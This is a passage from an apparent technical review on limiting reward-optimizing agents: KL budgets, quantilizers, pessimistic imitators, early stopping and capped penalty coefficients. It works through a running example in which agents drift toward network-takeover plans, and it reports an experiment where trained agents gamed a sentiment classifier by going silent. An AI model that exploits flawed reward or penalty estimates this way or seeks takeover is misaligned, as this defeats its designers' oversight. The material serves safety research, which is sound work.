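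Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a model trained to imitate people can be an unreliable base policy for a capable agent, however safe the people are. They assume that the designers' reward is imperfect and that a policy which nearly maximizes it would be unacceptably dangerous. Their argument has four premises:

1. In a new situation, an imitator must give some probability to actions that the demonstrator would never take, because the records do not rule them out.
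2. An optimizer can find such an action and make it far more likely.
3. Policies that nearly maximize reward have short descriptions, such as "search for the actions that bring the most reward".
4. An imitator that prefers simple explanations gives simple behaviours more probability than complicated ones.

An imitator has to leave some probability for unseen actions because of how developers train it. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to whatever the demonstrator did, so the loss is infinite if the demonstrator ever takes an action that the imitator gave zero probability. This training makes KL(demonstrator‖imitator) small, but a KL penalty on the agent limits KL(agent‖imitator). Cohen and colleagues point out that both can be tiny while KL(agent‖demonstrator) is infinite, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

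Suppose μ in the running example imitates human staff who never choose C or D, the two takeovers, but otherwise behave as μ does. The staff's KL divergence from the imitator is then only 0.002 nats. The KL-regularized agent with β = 0.742 has a divergence of 1.89 nats from the imitator, but its divergence from the staff is infinite because it chooses C 27% of the time and they never do.

### How large a budget the agent needs

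The main theorem combines the premises for an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives a hypothesis whose program is ℓ bits long a prior weight of 2^−ℓ. Once any event happens for the first time, some policy can reach any target value below the highest attainable utility while its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life stays within a bound. The bound depends on a constant and the lengths of three programs: one that computes the utility function, one that recognizes the event, and one that computes the target value multiplied by the probability that the imitator's model gave to the history so far. It does not depend on how safely the demonstrator behaved.

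The proof works as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrator. Write a modified version that agrees with it until the new event occurs, and then searches for a policy with nearly the highest utility and follows it.
2. The modified program is at most Δ bits longer, where Δ is the sum of the three program lengths and the constant. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
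3. Until the event occurs, the two hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weights.
4. Adding up the modified versions of all hypotheses gives a total weight of at least 2^−Δ. After the event, the imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it.

The density ratio is then at most 2^Δ, and the KL divergence is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. If Δ were 100 bits, a budget of 69 nats would let the agent follow the near-optimal policy all the time, and a budget of 20 nats would let it do so in 29% of runs. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole runs gives much better protection in this case, because it makes no course of action more than ten times as likely as the imitator does.

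More training data hardly helps, because it can make an event familiar but other simple events will still be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the arrival of a very late time step can be a simple event, because some enormous numbers have very short programs. The agent can also wait for such an event without using any of its budget, by imitating the base policy until the event occurs.

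For a penalized agent, the length of the utility program depends on how the agent receives its score. If the program had to contain the whole network behind P̂, it could be billions of bits long, and the theorem would guarantee almost nothing. But if the agent observes R − λP̂ as a signal at each step, the program can be short because it only has to add up the signal. Maximizing the signal might then involve taking control of whatever produces it. P̂ is also least likely to have relevant training data in a new situation, so the penalty and the base policy could fail together.

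The theorem shows that a dangerous policy exists within a certain distance of the base policy, but not that training would find it. The constant Δ covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. Cohen and colleagues consider it small but do not give its value. If it were 1,000 bits, the agent would need a budget of about 690 nats. At 0.01 nats per step, that would take 69,000 steps, which is longer than most current tasks but within reach of an agent that runs continuously.

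The larger limitation is that no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and a neural network may give less weight to "imitate people until something new happens, then search for reward" than the theorem requires. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about real predictors as they improve.

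### Total variation as an alternative

Limiting total variation is worse than limiting KL divergence, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent maximizing its utility under a cap on total variation makes an action more likely than the base policy does only if an unrestricted maximizer could choose that action. Shifting 1% of probability onto an action uses the same amount of total variation whether the base policy takes that action often or never, so the agent shifts probability to whichever action has the highest score.

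In the running example, a total variation cap of 0.1 lets the agent raise the probability of C from 0.1% to 10.1%. The agent takes this probability from the lowest-scoring plans and leaves B, the thorough overhaul, at 9%. The true value falls from 2.9 under the base policy to −1.2. The cap would let the agent choose C 10% of the time even if μ never chose it, whereas a finite KL budget would then rule C out.

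### The teacher experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument with a learned reward, not a power penalty. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral, an open language model from Mistral, wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. The base policy was also Mixtral, before any fine-tuning. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

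They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, but had trouble tuning it because either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so large that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a policy network that kept the agent within a KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained four agents with a budget of 10 nats and three with 20 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

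The agents moved toward saying nothing. A silent teacher tends to get an empty reply, which the classifier rates as neutral, giving a score of 0.5. The 20-nat agent used much of its budget early in the conversation to establish a pattern of silence on both sides, which Mixtral then continued with little further divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. The 10-nat agent couldn't guarantee silence, but it had moderate success using nearly all of its budget.

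With a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base policy, an agent can always follow a plan that the base policy follows one time in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. They conclude that the agents were probably further from the people who wrote Mixtral's training data than from Mixtral itself.

They then trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budget. This halved the budget per token but did not bring behaviour closer to the base policy. The share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

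GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which it chose the less optimized teacher, with margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
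| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can amplify a simple behaviour that an imitator considers unlikely. It does not test whether near-optimal policies are simple because they are optimal, since silence is simple whatever reward it earns, and it earned a high reward here because of a quirk in the classifier. The results come from only six agents, and a stronger model might have judged them differently from GPT-3.5-turbo, although the transcripts leave little doubt about the silence.

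### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is a different kind of imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had designed earlier. It keeps many models of the demonstrator and updates their weights as it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
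2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. Use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the imitator keeps two models of the network staff. One assigns a probability of 90% to routine upkeep, 9.9% to an overhaul and 0.1% to a takeover, while the other assigns 85%, 15% and 0%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, which gives 85%, 9.9% and 0%, and asks for help the remaining 5.1% of the time.

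If the demonstrator's true policy is among the kept models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Every density ratio against the imitator is then at least as large as the ratio against the demonstrator, so a KL budget is at least as strict when measured against the imitator. So is a cap on the density ratio, which is what a quantilizer needs. An agent with a finite budget also never does anything the demonstrator would never do. If the true policy starts with weight w, it stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

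This guarantee has several costs. The designer has to include the true policy among the models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often infeasible for human demonstrators, and has to estimate w in order to choose α. A smaller α is safer but leads to more requests for help. The expected sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions. The probability of asking therefore falls to zero, but the total number of requests may still be infinite. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t is consistent with a finite sum and gives about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

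In practice the imitator may need far less help than the bound allows. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, which was about 4% of the recommendations. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The true policy was among the models by design, so the example does not test what happens when that policy is missing.

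Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the kept set, but hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. They also expect an agent that stays close to human behaviour to be "decently superhuman" at most. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a related agent that is pessimistic about its reward instead of about the demonstrator. It provably does at least about as well as its human mentor in the long run, but the argument that it would do significantly better is informal.

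### Later work on asking and abstaining

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that an agent can approach its mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are permanent. Like the pessimistic imitator, their agent works with a known class of policies. The proof also assumes "local generalization", meaning that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. The agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Halving the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about four million times as many when n is 10. The agent also needs a reliable measure of similarity, because it will not ask for help if a new route to a takeover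 looks like routine upkeep by that measure.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a more practical method related to the pessimistic imitator. Its algorithm uses k separately built models. The designer believes at least s of them are safe but doesn't know which. The algorithm draws an output from one model at random and computes the probability each of the k models assigns to it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it abstains.

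With three models and s = 2, an output to which the models assign probabilities of 4%, 5% and 6% has a 90% chance of being accepted. A takeover to which one model assigns 30% and the others assign zero is never accepted. Over R rounds, the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, under any definition of unsafe. If each round has a 50% chance of acceptance, five rounds reduce the chance of abstaining to about 3% and limit the risk to five times that average.

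Kalai and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic distributions and image generation, not on agents under a power penalty. They warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the algorithm would usually abstain. Agreement between models can also mislead. If all the models learned from the same human records, they might all give an unfamiliar takeover a higher probability than those people would, and the algorithm would then accept it.

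## Early stopping: ending optimization before the estimate misleads

Training moves an agent away from its base policy μ through many small updates. Early stopping ends training while the estimated score S is still rising and keeps the policy reached so far. It adds nothing to the objective and works with almost any training method. It is hard to know when to stop, because S keeps rising after the true value V has begun to fall.

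A designer can set the stopping point in three ways:

- **By training steps.** Training ends after a fixed number of updates. This requires no measurement.
- **By KL divergence.** Training ends when the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence from μ.
- **By an outside check.** Training ends when some measure of true value, which the agent is not trained on, stops improving.

### The link to KL regularization

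In a simple case, stopping after a number of steps gives exactly the same policy as KL regularization. Suppose an agent chooses one plan from a list, and training adjusts the probability of each plan directly. The expected score is Σ π(x)S(x), so its gradient with respect to π(x) is S(x), which is the same at every step. Exponentiated-gradient training multiplies each probability by exp(ηS(x)), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1:

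πₜ₊₁(x) ∝ πₜ(x) exp(ηS(x)).

If training starts from μ, the policy after t steps is

πₜ(x) ∝ μ(x) exp(ηtS(x)).

The KL-regularized optimum is proportional to μ(x) exp(S(x)/β), so it is identical to the early-stopped policy when β = 1/(ηt). Training for twice as long therefore has the same effect as halving β. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves this equivalence for an algorithm that chooses at random among prediction models.

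The table shows the running example with η = 0.1.

| Steps | Equivalent β | KL (nats) | Plan B | Plan C | Expected score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 9% | 0.1% | 2.99 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.008 | 11% | 0.16% | 3.21 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.017 | 13% | 0.26% | 3.27 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.031 | 15% | 0.42% | 3.33 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.09 | 21% | 1.1% | 3.47 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.67 | 39% | 8.7% | 4.21 | 0.04 |
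| 20 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 18% | 79% | 7.31 | −30.7 |

The true value peaks at step 2. Most of the early gain comes from avoiding plan E, the open seizure of administrator rights, whose probability falls from 0.8% to 0.07% in the first step. By step 6 the agent does worse than the base policy. The expected score does not reveal this decline, because its rate of change equals the score's variance, which is never negative.

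An agent trained with a KL penalty from the start follows the same path as one trained without it, but slows down. Its policy after t steps is the tilt with coefficient β/[1 − (1 − ηβ)ᵗ], as long as ηβ is below 1. With β = 5, it approaches the policy that unpenalized training reaches at step 2 and never passes it, however long training continues. Without the penalty, the agent continues past that policy toward C, the useful takeover, so the designer has to stop training in time.

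Stopping after a fixed number of steps and stopping at a KL divergence limit give different results when the agent finds a plan with a much higher score. If C's score were 36 instead of 8, the agent would choose C about 42% of the time after two steps. A limit of 0.017 nats would end training earlier, because the divergence would already be 0.07 nats after one step.

The equivalence is exact only because the expected score is linear in the probabilities and training adjusts each probability separately. Paik and colleagues prove a looser result for gradient descent on smooth convex losses, where stopping early resembles a penalty on the squared distance from the starting parameters. Neural network training is not convex. The network's plans also share parameters, so an update that makes a harmless plan more likely can also make a takeover more likely.

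Paik and colleagues also bound the harm from errors in the simple case. If no plan's score differs from its true value by more than ε, then for any comparison policy π,

V(πₜ) ≥ V(π) − ηtε²/2 − KL(π‖μ)/(ηt).

The bound is tightest at ηt = √(2·KL(π‖μ))/ε, so the recommended training time is inversely proportional to the largest error. In the running example, ε is 50. If π always chooses plan B, the thorough overhaul, the best stopping time is less than half of the first step, and the agent's true value could still be 110 points below B's. One large error is enough to make the guarantee useless, even if μ rarely produces the plan with that error.

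### Where true reward peaks

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can move from its base policy before a learned reward misleads it. They used the prompts and models of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system from OpenAI. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized policies against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling.

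Two formulas fitted the results. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gain in gold score is

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

where the constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Both curves are fairly flat near the peak. At twice the peak's KL divergence, best-of-n has lost 17% of its largest gain and reinforcement learning 8%. The whole gain is gone at 4 times the peak's divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

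Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline was gentler. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a KL limit that works for one method may be wrong for the other.

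These curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55.

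In most of these experiments, the reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score still depended only on the KL divergence reached, whatever the penalty's coefficient. The penalty made training level off sooner, as it does in the simple case above. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They caution that this finding could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

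A designer can also stop, train a new reward model on the current policy's behaviour, and resume optimizing. If a and b stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds b·d·ln k to the gain. At the distance where the gain from a single round peaks, four rounds would give 2.4 times that gain. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it. For a power penalty, each round would require new, careful measurements of the true penalty P.

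Their results provide little evidence about how much harm stopping too late could do under a power penalty. A bad answer to a riddle lowers the average gold score slightly, whereas a takeover in the running example loses more than 40 points.

### Newer work on how far to optimize

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how the best stopping distance depends on the amount of data used to learn the proxy. In its model, responses have independent Gaussian true rewards with standard deviation σ, and the proxy is learned from M comparisons between pairs of responses. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality limits the gain of a policy at KL divergence K to σ√(2K). The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give the agent no information about the rest, so the gain is also at most about σ√(2 ln(2M)), roughly the expected maximum of 2M Gaussian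 draws.

Moving more than about ln M nats from the base policy therefore brings no extra benefit in this model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles that distance and raises the attainable gain by about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew in line with the square root of ln M, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, however, ln M itself fit about as well. They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses, but did not train policies by reinforcement learning. Their model also includes nothing like a takeover, because a response that the comparisons never covered is average in expectation.

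The single-peak theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* is too general because it puts conditions on the selection method but allows any bounded true reward. A designer who sees true reward rise and then fall therefore cannot rely on the theorem to conclude that it will not recover. Suppose the base policy in the running example also produced, with probability 10⁻¹⁵, a plan whose score and true value were both 20. The agent's true value would peak at 3.10 at step 2, fall to about −30 by step 20, and climb to 20 by step 40. The result does hold if true value rises and then falls only once as plans' scores increase.

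To find the peak, the paper's method reweights a single batch of scored responses from the base policy for each optimization strength. The method therefore can't account for plans missing from the batch. A batch of 1,000 plans from μ would miss C 37% of the time, and the calculation would then give no reason to stop.

An outside check during training avoids this problem, because the designer measures the policy that training has actually produced. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose a simple rule for companies that run many training jobs on shared computers. Their system evaluates each job at intervals, stops it after two consecutive drops in the evaluation score, and keeps the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). They compared this with two rules that need no evaluation score:

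| Stopping rule | Share of reward-hacking runs stopped | Share of healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive drops in evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point in training | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Zhang and colleagues simulated the training curves, and built the reward-hacking ones so that the evaluation score peaked 55% to 75% of the way through training and then declined. The comparison therefore shows that their rule detects a decline of this shape in a fairly reliable score. The system saved 24% of the planned computation when it evaluated jobs after every 5% of training, but less than 1% when it evaluated them only after every 30%.

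### A stopping rule based on geometry

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that requires a limit on how much the proxy reward can differ from the true reward, but no measurements of the true reward during training. A policy's occupancy measure has one number for each state-action pair, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per pair. If there are finitely many states and actions, the points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces, and every corner is a deterministic policy. A reward also has one number per pair, so it is a vector in the same space. A policy's average reward is the dot product of its occupancy measure and this vector, so the average rises fastest in the vector's direction.

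While the policy is inside the solid, training can move it straight along the proxy's direction, which also increases true reward as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only slide along that face in whatever direction still increases the proxy. This new direction may point away from the true reward, and true reward then starts to fall.

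Suppose a designer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, where θ is no more than 90°. If a training step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the proxy rises by ‖S‖ cos φ per unit of distance. Here ‖S‖ is the length of the proxy reward, leaving out any part that is the same for all policies. The true reward could be at an angle of φ + θ from the step, so it could fall if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The designer should therefore stop before the first step for which

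[S(πᵢ₊₁) − S(πᵢ)] / ‖dᵢ₊₁ − dᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖S‖,

where dᵢ is the occupancy measure of πᵢ. At θ = 30°, training should end when the gain per unit of distance drops below half its maximum. (The paper's pseudocode prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

If the gain per unit of distance only decreases during training, the rule is optimal in the worst case. Of all the policies training passes through, it stops at the one with the highest guaranteed true reward, given that the true reward may be any reward of a fixed size within θ of the proxy. If the gain sometimes increases, the rule may stop too soon, but it still prevents a fall in true reward.

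The paper tested the rule in small gridworlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. With the rule, it never dropped when the exact angle was known, but an average of 10% to 44% of the reward was lost, depending on the environment. Losses tended to be smaller when the angle was small. The rule has to guard against every reward within θ, so it often stops training when more would still help.

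The running example shows how conservative the rule can be. For a single choice, the occupancy measure is the list of the five plans' probabilities. S and V have a correlation of 0.70 under μ, but the angle between them is slightly over 90° because it gives all five plans equal weight, however rare they are. The rule would therefore end training before the first step and give up the gain of 0.21 available by step 2.

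If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the paper warns that the policy can do as badly as one trained without a stopping rule. A designer whose check missed both C and D would set θ to zero, and training would continue until the agent always chose C. The paper suggests estimating θ from expert judgements of true reward, or from the learning method and the amount of data. The rule also requires the occupancy measures. The designer can compute these exactly in small environments, but in larger ones has to estimate them from sample runs, which may contain none of the rare behaviour that matters.

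### Signals for a power penalty

None of these experiments involved a power penalty. Language-model developers can compare an optimized model with human ratings or a benchmark, but no standard benchmark measures how much power a plan would give an agent. A designer could look for a stopping signal in exact computation, in audits of the agent's plans, or in disagreement among several penalty estimates.

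In a small gridworld, a designer can calculate every auxiliary Q-value and compare the learned AUP penalty with the exact one at each checkpoint. This would show how soon the agent starts to exploit the estimate. The best stopping point in a gridworld may be far too late in a large environment, where the training data miss many more plans. Exact Q-values also don't help when the AUP formula is wrong, as in the off-switch gridworld.

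**Audits.** The designer can sample plans from the current policy and measure their true penalties carefully. As training makes a misread plan more likely, audits become more likely to find it. Suppose the designer in the running example audits 100 plans after every step and stops training when an audit first finds a takeover plan (C or D). These plans make up 0.25% of the agent's choices after step 1 and 0.34% after step 2, so there is a 45% chance of stopping by step 2. The chance rises to 84% by step 4 and 95% by step 5, which requires at most 500 measurements. Training has done little harm to the policy by then, since true value stays between 3.04 and 3.10 for the first four steps.

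The audited plans must be simulated or assessed before anyone carries them out. If the agent carried out 1,000 plans on the real network after each of the first five steps, about 29 of them would be takeovers. Going back to an earlier checkpoint would not undo those takeovers.

**Disagreement among estimators.** The designer can train several penalty networks and stop when their estimates for the agent's plans begin to diverge. This takes much less work than auditing because it needs no new measurements of P. In their review of earlier research, Aouad and colleagues note that combining several reward models can reduce overoptimization. But networks trained on the same data can share an error. If that data included no takeover by an unfamiliar route, the networks might all give C a low penalty, and the agent could move toward it without disagreement rising.

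A designer who uses one of these signals to choose the best checkpoint is again selecting on an imperfect estimate. At step 2 of the running example, true value varies between plans with a standard deviation of 2.7, so the average of 100 audited plans has a standard error of 0.27. If ten checkpoints had the same true value and each was estimated with this standard error, the highest estimate would overstate that value by about 0.42 points on average.

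Rare takeovers make this worse, because an audit that misses them makes a more heavily optimized checkpoint look better. At step 5, an audit of 100 plans finds no takeover a third of the time, and the measured value then averages 3.43. Audits at step 2 that find no takeover average 3.26. A designer comparing two such audits would usually choose step 5, although its real value is 2.94 and step 2's is 3.10.

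Choosing among ten checkpoints is still a much weaker search than training, which may compare millions of plans. The selection gets stronger if the designer uses the same audits to choose step sizes, penalty coefficients and random seeds, since every combination adds more candidates. A fresh audit of the chosen checkpoint gives an unbiased estimate of its average true value, as long as the designer doesn't choose again whenever the result is disappointing.

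## Capping the penalty coefficient

Quantilization, KL regularization and early stopping limit how far an agent moves from its base policy μ. A cap on the penalty coefficient λ instead limits how strongly the penalty estimate P̂ can influence the agent's choices. Raising λ strengthens the penalty, but it also increases the score the agent gains for each point by which P̂ underestimates a plan's true penalty P. A designer who fears a takeover may still want λ as high as possible, and some training methods raise it automatically.

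### The effect of a higher coefficient

Raising λ never raises the estimated penalty of the plan a maximizer chooses. If the agent chooses plan x at λ₁ and plan y at a larger λ₂, then

R(x) − λ₁P̂(x) ≥ R(y) − λ₁P̂(y)

R(y) − λ₂P̂(y) ≥ R(x) − λ₂P̂(x).

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)[P̂(x) − P̂(y)] ≥ 0, so P̂(y) is at most P̂(x). The first line then implies that the task reward cannot rise either.

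The true penalty can still rise. Suppose the running example had no plan C, the useful takeover. A maximizer would choose plan B, the thorough overhaul, for any λ between 0.07 and 2.5. Above 2.5 it would switch to plan D, the takeover that does little for the task. The estimated penalty would fall from 2 to 0 while the true penalty rose from 2 to 50, and a designer who tracked only the estimate would think the agent had become safer.

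The agent chooses D, which has a reward of only 2, purely because D's estimated penalty is zero. Capping λ prevents this, but it doesn't stop the agent from choosing C, whose reward of 10 ranks it first even at λ = 0, where the estimate has no influence. If C were available and D were not, the designer would need a λ above 6 to make the agent prefer plan A, routine upkeep. With both takeovers available, a maximizer chooses C when λ is below 4 and D when λ is above 4, so no value of λ makes the maximizer safe.

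The table compares the maximizer with the 0.1-quantilizer.

| λ | Maximizer's choice | Maximizer's true value | 0.1-quantilizer's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.17 | C | −40 | 2.45 |
| 0.17 to 2 | C | −40 | 4.37 |
| 2 to 3 | C | −40 | 3.86 |
| 3 to 4 | C | −40 | 2.06 |
| 4 to 6 | D | −48 | 2.06 |
| Above 6 | D | −48 | 2.49 |

The quantilizer chooses plan E, the open seizure of administrator rights, 8% of the time at λ = 0 and never at λ = 1. At λ = 5 it chooses D 1% of the time and has switched from B to A because B's estimated penalty is one point higher. D accounts for only about a fifth of the drop from 4.37 to 2.06, and the rest is usefulness lost to excessive caution. Capping λ at 2 would avoid both losses, but only because the quantilizer already keeps C rare.

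Ordinary noise in the estimate is another reason for a lower coefficient. Suppose task reward, true penalty and error are independent across plans, and the true penalty and the error are Gaussian. For each extra point of P̂, the expected true penalty rises by Var(P) / (Var(P) + Var(error)). Setting λ to this fraction ranks plans by their expected true value. The fraction is 1/2 when the true penalties and the errors have the same standard deviation, and 1/5 when the errors' standard deviation is twice as large. A designer who raises λ because the estimate is noisier therefore makes the ranking worse.

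### Capping the coefficient under KL regularization

Under KL regularization, the penalty multiplies a plan's weight by exp(−λP̂/β), so the penalty's influence depends on the ratio λ/β. If every estimate lies between 0 and M, and the designer keeps λ/β at or below c, this factor lies between exp(−cM) and 1. The penalty can then change the relative probability of any two plans by a factor of at most exp(cM), however wrong the estimates are.

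Without such a cap, a KL penalty with a fixed β gives little protection against a large λ. With β = 4.7 in the running example, the true value is 3.10 at λ = 1 and 2.97 at λ = 5. At λ = 20, the agent chooses D 5% of the time and the true value falls to 0.5. At λ = 50, it chooses D 97% of the time and the true value falls to −46. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never chooses D more than 1% of the time, however large λ is, because λ changes only the ranking of the plans. A fixed KL budget would also keep D rare.

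The highest estimate in the example is 30, so a designer who wanted to limit the estimate's influence to a factor of 10 would keep λ/β at or below ln 10 / 30 = 0.077, or λ at or below 0.36 when β = 4.7. At that cap, the true value would be 3.07, only slightly below the 3.10 at λ = 1, and the agent would choose E 0.24% of the time, compared with 0.8% under μ. The cap also limits how far a correct estimate can suppress a dangerous plan.

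### Multipliers that keep growing

Fixed coefficients are hard to choose, especially when an agent has several penalties. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and almost never running out of energy. They tested seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. When they imposed only the first two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations of weights met both and performed well at the task, but when they imposed all three, none of the 343 combinations did.

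Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed weight with a target. The designer chooses a limit d for the average penalty, and the algorithm adjusts λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average P̂ − d)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the estimate exceeds the limit and falls once the agent meets it.

If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier never stops rising. Suppose plan D did not exist in the running example and the designer set d = 0.5. The lowest available estimate would be plan A's, which is 1, so λ would rise by at least 0.5η at every update. With η = 0.1, it would reach at least 50 after 1,000 updates. By then the agent would be almost entirely minimizing P̂, and it would choose any plan with a slightly lower estimate, whatever its reward or true penalty.

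With D available, the agent can meet the limit, but only by choosing D at least half the time, because every other plan has an estimate of 1 or more. The multiplier rises to about 4 and stays near there while the agent chooses between the two takeovers, C a quarter of the time and D the rest. The average estimate is exactly 0.5, and the average true value is −46. The designer should therefore check that ordinary useful behaviour can meet a limit before choosing it.

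*Direct Behavior Specification* used simple yes-or-no checks on behaviour, so its agents had no learned penalty to exploit, but a growing multiplier caused a different problem. Roy and colleagues explain that when the agent takes a long time to find acceptable behaviour, the multiplier can grow large enough to cause huge policy updates and destabilize training. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a run in which the multiplier on an unsatisfied constraint kept increasing until the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed.

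### Bounding the multipliers

Roy and colleagues stabilized training by normalizing the weights so that the multipliers and the main task's weight add up to 1. This keeps the updates bounded, but the penalty's weight relative to the task's can still grow without limit. If the penalty has a weight of 0.99 and the task 0.01, the agent behaves as if λ were 99. To keep λ at or below 2, the penalty's weight must be at most two-thirds. Roy and colleagues also found that normalization leaves little weight for the main task while the agent is looking for acceptable behaviour, so they added a constraint that requires a minimum success rate at the task.

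*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (2022) does cap the penalty coefficient. The weights again add up to 1, but the reward's weight must also be at least as large as all the multipliers combined, so the combined penalties never have an effective coefficient above 1. The method also keeps the multipliers fixed until the robot has learned the task well enough to succeed in more than 60% of its last 100 attempts.

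In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used bounded multipliers to keep language models from overoptimizing learned and hand-written rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other used a classifier to compare the two replies' intent. They used an average of other text-quality metrics as the true evaluation. When they maximized either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They called the reward level at the peak the "proxy point" and used it as a target.

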